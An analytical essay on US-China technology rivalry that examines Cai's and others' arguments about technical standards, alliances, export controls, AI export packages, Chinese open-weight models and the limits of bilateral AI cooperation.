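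Cooperation did not end, as Cai and Wang themselves point out. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on science and technology. The new version covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies. This looks more like the targeted decoupling that some American advisers had recommended than an all-round war on Chinese science.

### Who writes the standards

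A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, such as the one that lets any 5G phone use any 5G network. Cai and Wang explain why companies benefit from writing one early. The company whose design becomes the standard already knows how to build to it, and often owns patents that others must license. As more customers buy compatible equipment, the standard becomes more useful to all of them and switching becomes more expensive, so a later design may never be considered, even if it is better.

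Cai takes this further in a single-authored 2026 article on emerging technologies and global security. She treats standards as rules that limit what governments can do before they make any decision. A country that has built its networks around one system has to regulate within what that system allows.

This explains why both governments care about standards, but not which one is winning. Cai and Wang say American companies keep control of international bodies by placing their executives as chairs. But they also report that a China Mobile representative leads a 6G project at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards, and is helping to build Chinese specifications into it. Both claims can be true if influence is divided, but that would fall somewhat short of American hegemony.

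The United States has also not followed a consistent strategy of exclusion in standards. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers feared that discussing technology with Huawei staff at standards meetings might break the law. Some held back, while Huawei could continue without them. In June 2020 the department changed its rules so that American companies could take part again, after officials found that they could not push Huawei out of a shared standard without losing American influence over it.

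### Alliances and fragmentation

Cai and Wang list alliances in several fields. The Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) has working groups on emerging technology and cybersecurity, and an investors' network. AUKUS extends to AI, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare. "Chip 4" brings the United States together with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to discuss semiconductors. Cai and Wang interpret it as an attempt to draw the industry back to America. The Minerals Security Partnership aims to reduce dependence on Chinese raw materials.

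They argue that overlapping small groups produce competing standards, slow the spread of technology to countries outside the groups, and make worldwide rules harder to agree. In an earlier article to which the doctoral student Zhang Ruoyang contributed, Cai gives the economic reasoning. Research advances fastest when knowledge, data and money move freely, because fewer people repeat work others have done. Rival systems would bring back that duplication and make it harder to deal with shared problems such as climate change.

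The claim about standards conflates banning a supplier with abandoning a standard, but a government can do the first without the second. Australia's 5G networks contain no new Huawei equipment, but they follow the same 3GPP specifications as China's. Most of the groups on Cai and Wang's list deal with weapons, investment or mining, and none of them writes mobile phone standards. There is a real danger of a split where companies must choose between incompatible chips and software, but export controls contribute more to this danger than Quad working groups do.

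Cai and Wang discuss the spread of technology mainly from the perspective of countries outside AUKUS. AUKUS exists partly to let its members share military technology that the United States used to withhold even from them. This speeds up the spread of technology to Australia, while China and most developing countries get nothing. Whether the world as a whole gains or loses depends on how much the members would have shared more widely without AUKUS, which for hypersonic missiles is probably very little.

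Cai's 2026 article undercuts the claim about rule-making. She describes a "patchwork" in which standards bodies, companies and technology alliances make rules side by side, with nobody in charge. She attributes this to technology itself, because risks from AI or networks cross borders and develop quickly, while treaties take years and private companies control much of what governments want to regulate. If she is right, much of the fragmentation would exist without any American strategy.

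The European Union also adds to it. Cai notes that in 2023 the EU sent officials to Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the Philippines to promote its AI Act as a global model. She also distinguishes the EU's "de-risking" from the American kind. She writes that Europeans want a wider choice of suppliers without decoupling from China, while American officials use the word to mean removing China. She therefore advises the Chinese government to treat the two differently.

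That distinction is hard to reconcile with the idea of alliances as an American tactic, because it implies that the partners have their own reasons for joining, and several do. Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in August 2018, nine months before the US listing, because it feared suppliers that a foreign government could direct. India began cooperating more closely after Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on their border in 2020. Japan has worried about mineral supplies since 2010, when Chinese shipments of rare earths were disrupted during a territorial dispute.

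American pressure still mattered. Cai points out that Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in January 2023, three months after the United States did. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that March that the controls would keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, prevent long-term dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Cai treats the aim of preserving technological leadership as the mark of hegemony when Americans state it.

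Cai and Wang write that technology decoupling could push more than 30 million people into poverty and cut global income by $1.4 trillion. They cite the World Bank's World Development Report 2020, which gives these numbers as the upper end of the possible damage from a worsening US-China trade conflict that also caused a slump in investor confidence. Cai and Wang kept the loss of confidence but replaced the trade conflict with technology decoupling, which the World Bank had not modelled. The figures therefore can't support their claim, though decoupling might well be expensive. IMF staff estimated in 2023 that decoupling could help raise losses to 8–12% of output in some countries.

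### Selling the whole stack

The Trump administration has also begun to promote AI exports, which earlier policy mostly restricted. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to sell chips, data centres, models, security and applications abroad as a full technology stack. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to submit proposals over 90 days from 1 April. Groups that keep a package ready for any approved buyer must cover every layer of the stack, while those formed for a single deal may supply just the layers it needs.

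Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives a detailed and critical account of the programme. Cai's centre published it, but Yao Xu, the centre's secretary-general, and Li Chenyao, a research assistant, wrote it. They grant that a package makes choosing easier for the buyer, but they worry that the US government will gain indirect influence over computing infrastructure around the world by selecting the sellers.

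Cai makes a broader case in her 2026 Qiushi article, which Tracking People's Daily translated. She does not mention the export programme, but her argument applies to it. She defines "digital hegemony" as resting on key technologies, platforms, data, and rules and standards, which strengthen one another. Good chips and software attract users, whose data improve the products, and the rules then protect the companies' position. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. She argues that developing countries supply users and data, while the profits go to American companies and local firms stay in low-value work such as building on someone else's AI model.

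This is a serious argument about market power that many European regulators would recognise, but it is weaker as an argument about the American state. According to the newsletter's commentary, Cai makes almost no distinction between the interests of American companies and those of their government, despite open disputes involving Nvidia and Anthropic. She knows about such divisions, because she described them at length in her August 2026 interview, but she leaves them out of the Qiushi article, which she wrote for Communist Party officials.

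Cai also says the United States pushes world trade rules that favour its technology companies, such as free movement of data across borders. It did so for years, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for those rules at the World Trade Organization, partly to keep its freedom to regulate those companies.

Cai objects both when the United States withholds technology and when its companies sell it everywhere. These complaints are compatible, because a dominant supplier can do harm both by refusing to sell and by setting harsh terms. But they need different remedies, since looser export controls would address the first complaint and might make the second problem worse.

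Whether a full stack spreads technology or locks in its buyers depends on how easily buyers can replace each part. A ministry that reaches an AI model through the internet can often switch to another within weeks. Moving away from Nvidia's chips is harder, because programmers have written so much software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Yao and Li report that some officials favour wider exports partly because these would strengthen CUDA's position, so lock-in is one of the aims at this layer. A country without a large data centre may still be better off with an American one than with none, especially if it can buy the layers separately.

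Political conditions can rule out options that are technically possible. Yao and Li note that the United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment as part of the arrangements that gave it access to advanced American chips. By exempting American-owned buyers, the November 2026 export rule also puts local data-centre companies at a disadvantage in the five countries it names.

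## Chinese AI models and technology nationalism on both sides

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight large language model, in 2026. Cai told Guancha.cn that the model was inexpensive and competent at complex tasks, and that it showed US chip controls had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. She added that Moonshot itself admitted in its technical report that the model still trailed the strongest closed American models, whose developers keep the weights private. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese but still some months behind the leading American systems.

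The controls failed if American officials wanted to keep Chinese companies from training models close to the frontier. If the goal was to preserve an American lead, the result is harder to judge, because the lead still exists but nobody can observe how large it would have been without the controls.

The controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than its models. In her paper on the "Thucydides trap", Cai cites a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. The controls are only part of the reason, because American companies also spend far more. She cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that American private investment in AI was almost 12 times China's in 2024 and about 23 times in 2025, though these figures leave out Chinese state funding. Yet according to the same index,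 the gap between American and Chinese models on important benchmarks shrank from double digits in 2023 to near zero in 2024. That probably overstates China's progress, because a benchmark can't separate two models that both score close to the maximum.

One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cai lists it among the US government's worries but doesn't consider how much it contributed to K3. The size of that contribution matters for her argument because a company that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader cheaply but can't easily overtake it. Another possible explanation is more efficient training, which Chinese engineers have had good reason to pursue. If efficiency explains most of the progress, the controls may have helped cause that progress.

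### Exclusion without a ban

By August 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese AI models. Cai thought officials could exclude the models from the American market without announcing a ban. They could put the developers on the Entity List or restrict American companies from hosting the models. They could also bar the models from government purchases, make companies that use them legally liable, issue security warnings and encourage public hostility.

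These measures would have quite different effects. The Entity List controls what others may send to a company, so listing Moonshot wouldn't by itself stop an American firm from running weights that Moonshot had already published. A limit on hosting would probably do more, because many businesses use models through a cloud provider and don't want to run their own. Warnings and liability would deter companies mainly because corporate lawyers are cautious.

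In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, and it warned of possible consequences for using American chips to train or run Chinese models. The Chinese trade economist Cui Fan describes the episode in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The department soon softened its press release on Ascend to a warning about risks. The guidance wasn't a formal regulation, but a company that depended on American suppliers had an obvious reason to follow it.

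The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips limits the computing power that Chinese developers can obtain for future models, but it does not restrict the models they have already published.

Cai argues that further restrictions would produce the result Washington fears most. Chinese companies have been trying to catch up with closed American models, and she thinks exclusion would shift the competition to a global open-source ecosystem. She offers no evidence that this is what American officials fear most. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were also publishing weights long before anyone proposed a ban, so a ban would at most strengthen a strategy they already had. They would also lose American users, including some of the outside developers who improve open models and build products on them.

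### From scarcity to diffusion

This prediction rests on Cai's broader claim that "scarcity" is giving way to "diffusion" in the AI competition. Cai means that the two countries once competed mainly over who had the most capable systems, and now also compete over how fast capabilities spread, how widely people use them and whose ecosystem they join.

K3 is a good example because a company in France or Japan can run it on American chips, so China's chip shortage doesn't limit its use there. The company can also keep its downloaded weights if relations with China worsen, which makes it less dependent than a customer who uses a closed model over the internet. Cai says China should offer such countries another option without trying to replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on China, and open weights suit that aim better than most exports do.

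When the interviewer asks about Gary Marcus, an American AI researcher who argues that the United States can't win the AI race, Cai agrees that model capabilities spread easily but says that chips, computing power, data, industrial ecosystems and military applications remain scarce. A developer that gives away its model's weights also has to earn money, and the obvious way is to host the model for paying customers, which takes a lot of chips.

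Cai also qualifies her view of how China will respond to pressure. She expects higher costs and substitution first, and thinks a leap in capability could follow only if China advanced in frontier technology, basic research, industrial application and the global ecosystem at the same time. She describes many obstacles besides chips. Hospitals, factories and laboratories keep data to different standards and have trouble sharing it. Many industrial and medical applications work but aren't yet reliable. Foreign users worry about data security and intellectual property. China also wastes computing power by building duplicate facilities or putting them where there is little demand.

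Cai's condition that everything must advance together looks too strong, because K3 came close to the frontier while China was, by her own account, still weak in advanced chips. She might reply that one good model isn't a leap in capability. But she doesn't say how to measure a leap, so it is hard to tell what result would count against her claim.

Substitution is well under way. In a study for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School describes how Huawei is helping Chinese suppliers build a chip industry that can survive sanctions. He thinks this may defeat the purpose of the US controls, and that the resulting stronger Chinese technology sector may support further decoupling. Cai doesn't discuss this political effect in the interview. Once Chinese firms have invested in replacing American products, they have a reason to oppose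 the return of those products, even if the US government drops its controls.

### Offensive and defensive technology nationalism

Technology nationalism is the view that a nation's security and power depend on its technological capacity, and that the state should therefore build and protect that capacity. Cai and Wang write that the US tech-war strategy is in essence "offensive" technology nationalism, which aims to preserve a country's advantage by suppressing competitors. They also call it mercantilism adapted to new conditions. Mercantilists, whose ideas guided much European policy in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, treated trade as a contest between states in which one side's gain was the other's loss.

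The comparison with mercantilism fits Donald Trump's second term better than the Biden years. Mercantilists wanted to export as many valuable manufactured goods as possible, whereas Biden's officials stopped American companies from selling some of their most valuable products. Trump's officials have promoted American AI abroad and taken a share of the revenue from chip sales to China.

The term "offensive" is easier to justify. Cui Fan cites a letter that the Republican congressman John Moolenaar sent to the Commerce Secretary in August 2025, proposing that the United States sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could make itself, and keep China's total computing power below 10% of America's. According to Cui, the aim was to take customers from Chinese chipmakers while keeping China dependent on American hardware. The limit on chip quality would rise as China's chipmaking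 improved, regardless of what China used the chips for. However, this was one congressman's proposal, and the administration later approved sales of Nvidia's H200 on considerably looser terms.

In 2020, the Chinese scholar Sun Haiyong distinguished two kinds of technology nationalism. Governments use the offensive kind to hold rivals back and the defensive kind to reduce their own dependence on others.

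Cai applies neither label to China in the 2025 paper, its China Daily version, the "Thucydides trap" paper or the August 2026 interview. In the "Thucydides trap" paper, she writes that open-source communities partly offset technology nationalism, without naming a country. Her recommendations for China closely fit Sun's defensive kind of technology nationalism. In China Daily, Cai and Wang call for self-reliance in key technologies and greater awareness of national security. They also want China to "continue to embrace globalization" and to manage the systemic risks of full-scale decoupling. In the "Thucydides trap" paper, Cai calls for chips, AI models and data platforms under Chinese control, and for deeper involvement in international research and open-source projects.

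China has historical reasons to want self-reliance. Qiao-Franco and colleagues recount that in 1952, during the Korean War, the United States and its allies barred China from buying hundreds of items that the Soviet Union could still buy. The allies dropped this "China differential" from 1957. A few years later the Soviet Union withdrew its specialists, and China lost access to technology from both blocs.

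This history doesn't fit well with Cai's explanation of American motives. In 1952, China was far too poor to threaten American primacy, and the United States restricted it because their armies were fighting each other. In 1985, when American officials wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, the Western allies made it easier to sell China advanced technology. So American controls have depended on China's alignment as well as its strength.

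### China's own export controls

The defensive label is harder to apply to China's export controls. In October 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry announced new rules on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronic parts. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell certain products made outside China if specified Chinese rare-earth materials accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. The rules also covered some products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. China suspended the rules the following month as part of the trade truce with the United States.

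Cui Fan defends the rules as a reciprocal and restrained response. China announced them ten days after the US Affiliates Rule and included a similar 50% ownership rule. The US government has long claimed authority over foreign products with American content. Cui also notes that China controlled about 900 items and listed 82 foreign organisations, while the United States controlled more than 3,000 items and listed over 1,100 organisations in mainland China alone.

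These totals are a poor measure of severity, because a rule on one material that almost everyone buys from China can do more damage than hundreds of rules on goods with many suppliers. Cui argues more convincingly that the United States pioneered these methods and can hardly call them illegitimate.

American critics objected to the reach of the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was taking on the whole world, since the licence requirement applied to every country. Critics also said that an equivalent American rule would require a licence for every sale, anywhere, of any chip made with American technology. Cui replies that the rules were fairer because they singled nobody out, and asks whether Americans would prefer a list of disfavoured countries like their own. This answers a charge of discrimination, but the critics had complained about reach. China had also singled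 out the United States in December 2024, when, as Cui reports, it announced that it would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony there.

Cui concedes that China had prepared for years to apply its export controls abroad. Communist Party leaders called in 2019 for faster work on laws that reach beyond China's borders, and regulations that took effect in December 2024 gave the commerce ministry the power it used in its October 2025 rules. The timing of those rules may well have been a response to the Affiliates Rule.

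Qiao-Franco and colleagues conclude that China built its export control system in response to what it saw as American exploitation of other countries' dependence. They say its main purpose is deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, with industrial policy secondary, and they expect China to use it again. The Dutch foreign ministry funded the study while the Dutch government was in a dispute with China over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. But the contributors include scholars from Peking and Tsinghua universities, and the study applies the word "offensive" to major economies' current use of export controls, not only to China's.

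Deterrence doesn't fit neatly on either side of Sun's distinction, because a government that practises it threatens to harm others to avoid being harmed. A useful test is whether the government withdraws the measure when the other side backs down. China suspended the October rules when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which suggests that the October rules were at least partly for bargaining. Most US chip controls have no such condition.

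Some American controls pass the test. In spring 2025 the United States stopped sales of chip-design software and aircraft technology to China, reportedly because China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. At talks in London that June, the US agreed to remove a series of restrictions and China agreed to process export licences. Cui thinks this was probably the first time American negotiators had made concessions on export controls, which they had always described as a non-negotiable matter of national security.

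China's treatment of American chips blurs the distinction further. Cui believes that in July or August 2025 the Chinese government stopped hoping for looser US controls and began to put more weight on protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition. The government's later refusal to let in most of the H200s fits this account. Its aim may be defensive, but it is closing a large market to a foreign supplier, which Cai and Wang call "punishment" when the United States does it to Huawei.

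So Sun's distinction can help readers classify individual measures by purpose, but it doesn't establish that one country is the aggressor and the other the defender. Cai comes close to this position in the "Thucydides trap" paper, where she writes that the more the two sides differ in how they see the trend in AI capabilities, the more likely each is to take offensive action in the name of defence.

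### Symbiotic rivalry and limited cooperation

In the same paper, Cai describes several ways AI adds to the danger of war between the United States and China. Neither government can reliably measure what the other's AI can do, whereas each side in the Cold War could count the other's missiles. Civilian AI can also become military AI with little modification, so an advance in medical imaging or logistics may look like a threat. A government that expects a disabling cyberattack at the start of a conflict also has a reason to strike first.

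She contrasts these dangers with the mutual dependence of "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争, also translated as "symbiotic competition"), which limits how far either country can go. Chinese AI companies still need American chips and software, while American companies need Chinese customers and refined minerals. Both countries are exposed to AI accidents and to attacks by third parties. Their researchers use the same code and tests and attend the same conferences, which gives each side a more realistic picture of the other.

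The economic part of this argument conflicts with her advice to China. If dependence on American chips discourages conflict, each step towards chips under Chinese control weakens that restraint, as does each new American source of rare earths. Governments can also exploit dependence, as China and the United States both did in 2025. Trade has not always been enough to keep the peace either. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

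Her argument about research communities is more persuasive, and K3 supports it. American analysts can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, so they need to guess less about what Chinese developers can do. The benefit is uneven because Chinese analysts can't inspect closed American models in the same way. Cai also recognises that openness is risky, because someone could quickly turn a civilian open-source model into a weapon.

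Cai's proposals for cooperation are modest. In the interview, she rules out early progress on core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips and military uses of AI. She looks instead for problems that cross borders, that no country can solve alone, and that the two governments can work on without revealing their most sensitive technology.

Her most urgent proposal, an exception to the rule about military uses, is for both governments to affirm that humans will keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did so in November 2024, so the task now is to preserve that commitment and make it more specific. Neither government could easily verify the other's compliance, because of the opacity of AI that Cai describes. But neither has much to gain from cheating, because a leader who let a machine decide would give up control of their own weapons.

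She also suggests shared methods for testing whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, and whether AI agents depart from the goals people give them. The two countries could agree on standards for such tests without exchanging dangerous biological data. Other proposals include channels for reporting serious model failures, compatible labels for AI-generated content, and joint work on public health, climate and disaster warnings.

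A promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities would be harder to keep. Cai's own paper notes that attackers can plant hidden access in a network during peacetime and save it for a war, so each government would have to trust that the other had given up an advantage it could secretly keep.
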